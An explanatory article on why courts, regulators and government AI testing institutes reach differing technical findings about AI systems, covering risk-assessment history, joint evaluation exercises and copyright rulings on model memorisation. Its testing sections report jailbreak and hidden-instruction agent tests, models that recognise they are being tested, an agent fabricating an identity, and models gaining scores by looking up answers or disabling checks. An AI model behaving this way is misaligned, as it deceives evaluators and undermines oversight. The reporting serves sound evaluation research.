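# Inconsistent technical findings about AI systems across courts and regulators

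## What a technical finding is and how two authorities come to differ

Courts, regulators and government laboratories in different countries examine many of the same artificial intelligence (AI) systems and sometimes report different facts about them. Some investigate whether a chatbot can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Others have to settle a claim between two parties. In November 2025, judges in London and Munich disagreed, in cases about different models, on whether a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour) hold copies of the works in its training data. Because of such disagreements, a company may face opposite obligations in two markets, and the same safety rule may keep a product off sale in one country but not in another that has adopted it.

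Many of these disagreements have little to do with facts. A *technical finding* is an authority's statement of what a system is, does or can do. A *legal conclusion* is what follows from the findings under a particular law. A *risk decision* is a judgement on whether a known risk is acceptable and what to do about it. A headline such as "Regulator finds chatbot unsafe" mixes all three.

### One system in two countries

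Suppose a company sells a chemistry assistant, a chatbot for university laboratories, in Country A and Country B. A government laboratory in each country asks it the same 200 questions about dangerous syntheses and gets a usable answer to 30 of them, so the technical findings agree. Country A's law forbids the sale of any product that gives material help with chemical weapons, so its regulator concludes that the company has broken the law. Country B's law covers only products on sale to the general public, so the company has not broken the law there. The risk decisions may still be more lenient in Country A. Its ministers could let the assistant stay on sale to laboratories that check every user's identity, while Country B's health ministry, which has no power to ban it, could decide that 30 usable answers are too many and advise universities to stop using it.

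More testing would not resolve the disagreement between these two governments, since neither doubts the other's count. Their legal conclusions would continue to differ unless one legislature changed its law or both countries signed a treaty. Their risk decisions could differ permanently, because the two publics may want different amounts of protection. But if the laboratory in Country B had counted 4 usable answers, the governments would disagree about a fact, and exchanging transcripts or running a joint test might settle the question.

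In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council drew a similar line for chemicals, after examining how four federal agencies judged their cancer risk. In the National Academies' *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its report, the committee used *risk assessment* for characterising a possible harm to health, including the uncertainties, and *risk management* for choosing a regulatory response, which involves politics, cost and value judgements about how much risk is acceptable. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) endorsed the distinction for its own use in 1984, according to its *Risk Assessment-Risk Management Interface* (2015). The committee also recommended that agencies publish their assessments before they decide, submit them to outside peer review and follow uniform guidelines, as Warner North recounted in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment*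 (1993).

The committee did not think the line between science and policy was clean. One of its examples concerned a nitrosamine, a cancer-causing compound, and the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million. Three mathematical models, applied to the same experiment, gave 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninety-fold spread. The data could not show which model was right, because several such models fit the results of animal experiments reasonably well and differ only at doses far below those tested. Even the largest study on record, with 24,000 animals, could measure only the dose behind a 1 per cent rise in tumours, while regulators often worried about risks as low as one in 100,000. Somebody has to pick a model, and a scientist who picks the most cautious one is making a policy choice, even though the result looks like a measurement. The committee concluded that agencies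 could not eliminate this mixing of the two and should openly state each judgement and the reason for it. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), written by a later committee, added a less linear scheme beside the original one.

AI testers also have to extrapolate from what they can observe to what they want to know. A tester may have an assistant's answers to 200 test questions and want to know what a determined chemist could achieve with it in six months. A cautious estimate and a relaxed one will both fit the transcripts.

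### How courts and agencies establish facts

A civil court finds facts to settle a dispute, and it relies mostly on what the parties present. In England and the United States each side usually hires its own experts, while a German judge who needs technical help normally appoints one. Courts generally accept undisputed points without proof, and judges seldom test a system themselves. The court applies a *standard of proof*, which is how sure it must be before it treats something as a fact. In ordinary English and American civil cases a fact need only be more likely than not. German civil procedure requires the judge to be firmly convinced that it is true. Appeal courts mostly leave findings of fact alone. In the US federal system they overturn a trial judge's finding only when it is clearly erroneous.

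The reliability of a court's finding therefore depends on its *record*, the evidence the court had when it decided. The finding is limited if, for example, a developer's lawyers conceded a point about how the model stores data, or the claimant's expert tested an old version. A court in another country, hearing different parties, decides on a new record.

A regulatory agency can gather evidence by running tests, inspecting premises or requiring companies to hand over their results, and it can usually reopen a finding when better evidence arrives. How much it can demand depends on its statute. The National Academies committee noted that programmes which approve pesticides or new medicines before sale could insist on enough data for a full assessment, while other programmes had to find data themselves. Statutes also differ in how an agency must act on a finding. Some American laws require an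 agency to weigh risk against cost, but under the Delaney clause of US food law an affirmed cancer hazard was enough for a ban.

When a company challenges an agency's technical finding in court, the judges usually ask whether the agency had adequate evidence and reasoned properly from it, rather than deciding the technical question afresh. This is called *deference*. US courts still defer to agencies' findings of fact, although the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. EU courts show similar restraint towards complex technical assessments and look for manifest errors. Two courts can therefore uphold contradictory findings by two agencies without either court making a mistake, because each has confirmed only that its agency could reasonably have reached its finding on the record before it. Such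 a judgment adds little independent evidence about the AI system.

### The government testers

Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that test advanced AI models but do not regulate them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), set up in November 2023, carries out *evaluations*, which are structured tests of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards, often before the developer releases the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that these tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, but the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, ranks the lack of statutory access second among ten gaps. It warns that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access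 before release nor any action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's own.

In October 2026, British ministers sought firmer powers by tabling an amendment to a cyber security bill so that the government can learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a comment piece that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interpreted a new clause in the same bill as much broader, granting wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

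The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Companies take part by agreement. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI accepted new terms that May, under which CAISI tests their models in classified environments (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already updated their 2024 agreements, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

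In August the White House finalized the details of a separate set of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. An official did not describe the metrics or how the government would report results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A foreign authority that learned only the outcome of such a test could not tell what the testers had measured.

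The European Union combines testing with enforcement. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can request information from model providers and sanction them. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, this difference in mandate can hinder data sharing, especially with institutes that focus on national security.

All three belong to the International Network, which also includes Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network is a forum with no authority over companies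 or its own members. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), the members planned joint tests and said they might share results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate". They did not promise to accept one another's findings. Members also pursue national interests. NIST (2026), for example, said CAISI would use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for rigorous measurement.

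### Where two findings part

In the earlier example of the chemistry assistant, one laboratory got 30 usable answers and the other got 4. Four things could explain the difference: the object tested, the question asked, the evidence and method used, and the threshold for calling something proved. It helps to check them in that order, because comparing methods means little if the laboratories tested different things.

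A product's name rarely identifies the *object* of a test exactly. A commercial chatbot consists of a model, the company's standing instructions to it, settings, perhaps tools such as web search, and *safeguards* (measures to stop misuse, such as a filter on requests). The company can change any of these from one week to the next. Country A's laboratory may have tested February's version through the interface for programmers, without the filter, while Country B's tested the public website in May. Their counts can then differ and both be right. An *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters are public, removes part of the difficulty because every laboratory can run the same model, though not necessarily with the same settings and safeguards.

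Authorities may also have different questions to answer. A tester applying a weapons law wants to know what the assistant can do when a determined expert uses it, while a tester applying a consumer law wants to know what it tends to do for an ordinary customer. For this reason, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the first guidance that the International Network's members have agreed on, separates capability evaluations from propensity evaluations. It also tells testers to define what they are measuring before they begin.

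Whether a difference in law justifies a difference in findings depends on what each authority needs to know. The National Academies committee compared the statutes of the four agencies it studied and was not convinced that they gave any legal basis for performing risk assessments differently, as opposed to using the results differently. That reasoning works for a chemical, because every agency needs to know roughly the same thing, namely whether it causes cancer and at what dose. It also applies to two safety agencies that test one AI model for the same danger, but not to a copyright judge, who has no use for a count of dangerous answers.

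*Evidence and method* cover what evidence each authority had and how it produced that evidence. One agency may hold the developer's internal test results while another has only its own. One laboratory may put each question to the assistant once, while another may reword it fifty times, add tools and keep the best answer. Testers use the term *elicitation* for the prompting, tools and effort that draw out what a model can do. Too little elicitation leads them to underestimate the model. NAAIMES also warns of the opposite error, in which elicitation is fitted so closely to one test that the score misleads.

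Under the Network's guidance on comparing results, testers should always score answers by the same criteria and with the same graders, but whether they should use the same prompts and settings depends on their purpose. Identical prompts make results easier to compare, but a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. A tester who wants to know the worst that a system can do therefore has good reason to adapt the prompts and settings to that system, even though this makes the result harder to compare with results from other countries.

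Last, authorities may apply different *thresholds* for treating a claim as established. Suppose both laboratories hold identical transcripts and their chemists are divided over whether the 30 answers would work. A judge who must be convinced will not treat the danger as a fact, whereas an agency with a duty to prevent harm may treat it as established. Scientists also set thresholds. The National Academies committee's list of judgements included what statistical significance a result needs to count as positive, and whether one positive animal study is enough or a second must confirm it. Authorities with different thresholds can seem to disagree more than they do. "The claimant has not proved that the assistant can do this" is compatible with "there is good reason to think that it can", though the losing side will often cite the first as if it meant that the assistant cannot.

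### Why a common standard needs findings that travel

Suppose Countries A and B both ban the sale of any chemistry assistant that gives usable answers to more than 20 of the 200 questions. With counts of 30 and 4, the same assistant is illegal in Country A and legal in Country B. The company can quote the lower count wherever it likes, and the regulator in Country A has no reason to rely on the other laboratory's work, so it tests everything again.

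Countries would gain more from agreeing on how to measure AI systems than on what limits to set. Before the International Network first met, *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared shared definitions to a measuring stick. Governments would all use the same scale, and each would set its own limit according to its tolerance of risk, as CSIS thought they already do for cars and aircraft. CSIS also had trade in mind, since a company that must prove a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions may find the cost prohibitive.

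The Network's members have agreed on only part of a common approach to measurement. Their 2026 guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers, and mostly tests of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. It also leaves out how to interpret results, although in 2024 the members had hoped to share approaches to that as well. For the chemistry assistant, two laboratories that followed the guidance would have common advice on how to arrive at the number 30, but none on whether the filter in front of the assistant would hold against a patient attacker, or on how dangerous 30 usable answers are. Tests of agents are next on the members' list, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

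## Why the same test of the same model gives different results

The counts of 30 and 4 usable answers were for an invented chemistry assistant. Government laboratories have produced similar but smaller gaps in real tests, even when they gave the same published questions to the same open-weight model. Producing a score takes several steps, and the tester makes a choice at each one.

### From model to score

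Suppose a laboratory wants to know how well a model solves arithmetic word problems. It first picks a *version* of the model. Two laboratories can make sure they have the same version of an open-weight model by downloading the same file.

*Hosting* a model means running it on suitable computers. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. To save memory, a host may *quantise* the model by rounding each parameter to 8 bits or fewer, which can change some answers. Software faults can also make a model perform worse. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network's guidance on automated tests, warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, and that an average score can hide the problem. Testers should therefore try a few questions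 first and compare the results with the developer's. This catches a broken installation, but a laboratory that investigates only the scores that disagree with the developer's will bias its findings towards the developer's.

The *prompt* is the text that the model receives. It may contain only the question or also include instructions and solved examples (an "eight-shot" prompt has eight). Testers often tell the model to reason step by step before it answers, a technique called *chain of thought*.

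A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one, a step called *sampling*. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, but answers can still vary, for example because a provider processes requests in batches.

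The laboratory must also decide how many attempts to allow and how to combine the results. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30 per cent of attempts. A laboratory that averages ten attempts will record about 30 per cent. Another laboratory may count the problem as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, which will happen about 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

An *output limit* caps the length of a model's response and so the cost of the test. If the limit is too tight, a model that reasons step by step reaches it before stating an answer, and the laboratory records an error even if the reasoning was sound.

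The last source of variation is *scoring*. For arithmetic questions, a program usually searches the text for a number and compares it with the correct one, and a badly written program may reject "1,200 dollars" when the correct answer is stored as "1200". When a good answer can take many forms, testers often use a second AI model as a judge and give it written criteria.

### Three laboratories test Llama

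In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B as a trial run for the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network (2024) published the results to show how joint testing works, and acknowledged that the two main tests were probably too easy for leading models. These were GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage.

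On GSM8K, all three institutes used eight solved examples and chain of thought, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Singapore measured 89.9 per cent, against 94.8 in Britain and 96.4 in the United States. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to the output limit and to how their programs extracted the answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2.

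On SQuAD 2.0 the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. The test's score, F1, combines precision (the share of the model's words that match the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer's words that the model supplied):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "1066" and the model writes "It happened in 1066", recall is 1, precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.4. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible can therefore raise its score without improving its reading. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples. Singapore added four examples. The American team, which got the highest score, gave no examples but used chain of thought and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this test.

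| Test | Singapore | UK | US | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results (%) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 3.4 |
| GSM8K, after the correction (%) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 4.7 |

The standard deviation measures how far the three scores lie from their average. For the first GSM8K results, the average is 93.7 and the scores differ from it by −3.8, 1.1 and 2.7 points. The squares of these differences add up to 22.9. Dividing by two (one less than the number of laboratories) gives a variance of 11.5, and its square root, 3.4, is the standard deviation.

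ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, separates two sources of such variation. *Repeatability* is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats the same method on the same item with the same staff and equipment. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when different laboratories apply the same method to the same item. The standard connects them through their variances:

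reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance

The three SQuAD 2.0 scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so their variance is about 22. The British and American teams reported errors of 0.4 and 0.3 points, and the Singapore team did not report one. If those errors represent the variation within a laboratory, their squares (0.16 and 0.09) are less than 1 per cent of the total variance, and almost all of it comes from differences between laboratories. A reader who saw only the American result, 82.7 plus or minus 0.3, would not have expected the British score of 73.3. Under a rule that required a score of at least 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore.

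The 4.7 points measure how far results can spread when laboratories agree on the test but each chooses its own prompt. They are not a reproducibility figure in the strict sense of ISO 5725, which requires the laboratories to use the same method. The corrected GSM8K figure of 0.9 points is closer to that definition and not much larger than the errors of 0.5 and 0.6 points that the American and British teams reported.

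Three laboratories give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between laboratories. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it, or about 2.5 to 30 points for SQuAD 2.0. The three teams also met every week, and laboratories with no such contact might differ more. Toxicology laboratories have compared results on shared samples for decades, and their comparisons usually include more laboratories.

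Two authorities with identical data could disagree about whether one model is better than another if they use different definitions of accuracy. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on one fixed set of questions, from *generalised accuracy*, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. The margin of error is wider for generalised accuracy because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. NIST compared 22 models on three tests and found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

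The error margins in the 2024 pilot seem to be for generalised accuracy, meaning accuracy on all questions of the same kind as those in the test. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and for a score of 96.4 per cent the usual formula for standard error, √(0.964 × 0.036 / 1,319), gives 0.5 points, the same as the American figure. But all three laboratories used the same questions, so luck in the choice of questions cannot explain any of the gap between their scores.

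### Languages, agents and AI judges

In the pilot, the American institute also tested Llama in fourteen languages but gave it solved examples only in English. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili. The Network's next exercise, in February 2025, focused on languages, and in July 2025 it published a third exercise, on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

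*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight countries and the EU tested the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking* (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). Singapore ran the tests in every language. Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese prompts, with the models hosted slightly differently. A third model judged every response, and people who knew the language then checked the judgements. According to the human reviewers, one model responded acceptably to 85.1 per cent of prompts on average and the other to 73.7 per cent. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English.

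The AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of Japanese responses, 15.0 per cent of Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin ones. The figure was 5 per cent or less in four of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The judge treated the response as a factual answer with a caution attached, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

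Human labels were also imperfect. Most languages had few annotators, and some annotators changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Local law also affected the grading. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese responses, pointed out that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. A tester in a country with a longer copyright term could mark the same response as a failure without either tester making a measurement error.

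One part of the exercise reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly malicious, some had a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or file, and others were innocent but easy to carry out unsafely. Agents had to refuse the malicious tasks and complete the innocent ones safely. The larger model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the smaller one 23 per cent.

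The AI judges did worse on agent tasks than on conversations. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one judge disagreed with the human annotators on about 23 per cent of tasks on average, ranging from 15 to 36 per cent depending on the language. The other disagreed on about 28 per cent on average, ranging from 23 to 41 per cent. An average of 23 per cent is about 36 tasks out of 156, so a laboratory that relied on an AI judge could report a very different pass rate from one that used human annotators on the same transcripts. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the annotators. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question, the annotators recorded a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges recorded a pass.

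A model can also pass a safety test because it is incompetent. The Canadian team found that one model seemed harder to attack through hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. After reading the transcripts, the team concluded that the model often left harmful tasks unfinished because it failed to operate the Farsi tools. The team expected the model to become less safe in Farsi as its command of the language improved.

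The other part of the agent exercise covered hacking skills. British, Australian and EU testers gave two open-weight models 119 security puzzles, starting from the same settings of ten attempts per puzzle, a temperature of 0.7 and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied different settings, so the exercise did not measure how much results differ between testers. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, but a more capable model might have used the extra tokens.

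Higher temperatures reduced one model's success rate. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their detailed results, but it appears as Model F in both their closing list of lessons and the British summary. A tester who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

How the laboratory combined attempts mattered more. On one set of 79 puzzles, Model E solved 39 in some attempts but not in others, and Model F had 45 such puzzles. For about half the puzzles, the result depended on whether the laboratory averaged the attempts or counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded.

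### Models that recognise a test

A common method cannot help much if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. In the agent exercise, at least two English transcripts from the larger model and five from the smaller one contained remarks suggesting that the model thought it was in a simulation. One agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for a US social security number. It did so, then added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Unrealistic tools caused much of this, but Seah and colleagues found cases that the tools did not explain.

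Testers often worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, which would make it look safer than it is. The agent with the false identity erred in the other direction, carrying out a harmful task that it might have refused if it had believed the task was real. A tester who does not know which effect is stronger cannot correct the score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

NAAIMES advises testers to report any sign in the transcripts that a model suspects it is being tested, and to discuss how this might affect the result. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and researchers are still looking for a way to measure this. Two laboratories that use the same artificial setting may get similar results and both be wrong about how the model behaves with customers. If one of them builds a more realistic setting, their results may differ, and the result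 from the more realistic setting deserves more weight even though only one laboratory obtained it.

### What a shared protocol can settle

The 2026 guidance deals mainly with planning and record-keeping. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the agency's January draft on choosing, running and reporting automated tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February, reports that Network members agreed testers should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report each evaluation separately with the elicitation used, and state the uncertainty of the results. The Network's July guidance adds that testers should record the model version, the provider, the version of the test code and every setting, and keep complete transcripts from both the model and any AI judge.

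These records help a second laboratory find out why its result differs. The three institutes could correct their scores on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, because they had exchanged code and transcripts. Laboratories cannot always share this material for tests on weapons or hacking, because the questions may be dangerous. UK AISI reported in July that Canada's AI safety institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding hazardous questions and successful jailbreaks. Disagreements about these tests may therefore be harder to resolve than disagreements about arithmetic tests.

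If testers agree on a protocol in advance, they can all use the same model version, quantisation, output limit, method of extracting answers, number of attempts, rule for combining attempts, AI judge and judging criteria. The pilot teams suggested writing down the whole experiment beforehand, which scientists call *pre-registration*. Alternatively, one body can do all the testing. In summer 2026 NIST launched a voluntary programme that tests models on hidden data through a common interface, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hidden questions also prevent developers from training their models on the test.

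Laboratories can agree on a wrong result. One puzzle in the agent exercise gave the model the wrong file name, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Laboratories that used the puzzle unchanged would all tend to underestimate the model. ISO 5725 treats *trueness*, the closeness of the average result to the true value, separately from the agreement between results.

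The gap between 73.3 and 82.7 on SQuAD 2.0 comes from elicitation. The American team put more work into its prompt, which is not a mistake that a protocol could correct. Requiring a single prompt would bring the scores closer together but hide what the extra work achieved. A protocol could instead set the amount of effort, for example a number of working days, and let each team write its own prompts. To prevent false gains, it can also follow the NAAIMES recommendation to refine prompts on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and report only the score on a separate part that the testers have not seen.

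How hard testers should try to elicit an answer depends on the authority's question. Under a weapons law, the highest valid score is the most informative. A laboratory that elicits the dangerous answer has shown that the model can give it, whereas another laboratory's failure may show only that its prompts were worse. An average of the two would understate the danger. Testers have to read transcripts to check that a high score is valid, because models sometimes get one by searching for the answers online or disabling the checks on their work. Under a consumer law, the result from a typical prompt is more useful than the highest one.

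Money also affects elicitation. A laboratory with a small budget will try fewer prompts and allow fewer attempts, so its scores for dangerous abilities will tend to be lower than those of a richer laboratory testing the same model. The Network has not settled which parts of an evaluation a poorly funded tester should prioritise. UK AISI summarised advice from France's evaluation institute, which suggests starting with light tests and asking which decision the results will inform and what result would change that decision.

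## Copyright courts on whether a model contains its training data

Government testers measure how a model responds to prompts, while copyright judges have had to decide whether a model's parameters, or weights, contain copies of the songs, photographs or books in its training data. If they do, a company that keeps the model on a server in Germany or offers it for download in Britain may be copying those works there, even if it trained the model in the United States. Lemley and Cooper (2026) write in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that the answer may decide whether many language models are legal. They count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright.

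### How a work can come back out of the weights

During training, a model predicts each token in a text, and software adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. A sentence that occurs once among trillions of tokens usually leaves little trace. If a song lyric appears on hundreds of websites, training adjusts the weights in the same direction hundreds of times, and the model may come to give nearly all the probability to the right word at every step. Searching the file of weights would not reveal the lyric, but running the model from the first line may produce the rest. *Memorisation* is a model's retention of training material in a form that allows its reproduction, and *extraction* is getting that material out.

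Researchers can put a number on it. They give the model 50 tokens from a book and calculate the chance that it continues with exactly the next 50. That chance is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each correct token in turn:

chance of the whole passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

To have an even chance of reproducing a 50-token passage, a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6 per cent on average. At 90 per cent, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent, and at 50 per cent to around one in a quadrillion. A tester who prompts the model once will almost certainly miss a passage with a 0.5 per cent chance, but one who prompts it 200 times will probably see it. A tester who can read the token probabilities can calculate the chance without generating the text. Anyone can read them in an open-weight model, but a commercial provider can limit which ones it reveals.

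Whether a 0.5 per cent probability counts as memorisation depends on the purpose. It is too low for someone to read a book by prompting the model, but a model would hardly ever give such a high probability to 50 tokens of ordinary prose that it had never seen, so the figure is good evidence that training on the passage affected the model. Testers also have to rule out text that any competent model could guess, such as the alphabet or a standard legal notice, which they can do by running the same test on similar material from outside the training data.

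In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues applied this method to whole books, moving the test passage along a few characters at a time. They counted the passages that a model would complete correctly more than half the time. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, such passages covered about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel but 0.13 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. Even the largest models had memorised little of most books. Llama 1 65B, an older model of similar size, had memorised only 4.4 per cent of the Harry Potter novel. One likely reason is that Meta trained the newer model on about ten times as much text, in which quotations from famous books recur more often.

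Image generators can also reproduce some of their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the 350,000 most repeated images in the training data of an early version of Stable Diffusion. They generated 500 pictures from each image's caption and recovered about a hundred of the originals. The model's weights take up a few gigabytes, or about two bytes for each of the billions of pictures used to train it, so it cannot hold copies of them all. It could still hold a copy of a photograph that appeared hundreds of times.

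Whether a model contains its training data is therefore too general a question, because the answer depends on the work, the version of the model, and how much effort to extract the work counts as fair. The judges in London and Munich had very different material to consider.

### London: Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the British-registered company behind Stable Diffusion, in the High Court. According to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*, Getty abandoned its claim over training for lack of a link to the United Kingdom, and its claim over specific outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. Blocking a prompt changes what users can get from the service but not the model's weights. It nevertheless removed from the trial the part of the case in which Getty would have compared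 its photographs with the generator's pictures.

The remaining copyright claim concerned imports. British law forbids a company to import or distribute an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such an article. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that Getty did not contend that the model stored any of its photographs. Getty argued that the law did not require this, because making the weights had involved copying. Getty therefore did not have to show that anyone could recover a particular photograph, and the judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, did not have to decide the matter photograph by photograph.

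In November 2025 the judge rejected Getty's claim that Stability had imported an infringing copy into Britain, though she agreed with Getty on several points. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she ruled that an "article" could be intangible, so the weights qualified, and that making them available for download in Britain, followed by actual downloads, amounted to importation. She also found that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability knew or had reason to know it. The claim failed because she found that the weights were not a "copy". In a passage that Wiggin (2025) quotes, she said that training on the photographs had altered the weights but that by the end the model stored none of them. The weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features" that the model had learned. Adde (2026), a barrister's account also titled *Getty Images v Stability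 AI*, stresses that on the evidence the weights had never contained a copy.

The judge did find limited infringement of Getty's trade marks, because some versions of the model had generated pictures with recognisable watermarks. Models tend to memorise a watermark that recurs across a huge number of training pictures. But the watermark is not one of the photographs, so it could not support Getty's claim that the weights were a copy of them.

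### Munich: GEMA v OpenAI

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued two OpenAI companies over nine well-known German song lyrics, among them Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". It claimed that OpenAI had infringed its rights through both memorisation, meaning that the lyrics were stored in the model, and regurgitation, meaning that memorised text appeared in the model's answers.

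LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) records as fact that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot, in ordinary German, for the text of each song, its author, its chorus and its first two verses. They used GPT-4 and custom assistants they had built on GPT-4o, with web search switched off, and filed screenshots of the answers beside the original lyrics. The answers contained altered versions of the lyrics, but long stretches matched the originals.

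The Regional Court held that, even under the strict German standard of proof, comparing an original with the answer to a simple prompt could establish memorisation, because the lyrics were too long and complex for chance to explain the match. A reproduction needs a physical fixation that people can perceive at least indirectly, through a technical device. For the court, it was enough that the lyric was in the model, broken down into parameters, and that a prompt could bring it back. GEMA did not have to point to a separate block of data that held the lyric. The court also refused OpenAI the exception for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections), which in its view covers copies that a developer makes while assembling training data but not copies inside the trained model.

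The answers were a separate infringement, and OpenAI was liable for them because the questions were too plain to count as provoking them. A user who works hard to provoke an infringing answer may be responsible for it instead. How an answer was elicited therefore matters legally in Munich in a way it does not for a safety tester. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the court dismissed GEMA's other claim, that attributing garbled lyrics to the lyricists violated their personality rights.

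With web search off, several matching verses could come only from the model's weights. The tests are open to objection because the claimant's own lawyers ran them and instructed their custom assistants to act as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full, but those instructions could not have supplied the words. Excessive elicitation, in which the tester's effort rather than the model produces the result, is a concern when a prompt contains part of the answer, and the lawyers' questions contained little more than titles.

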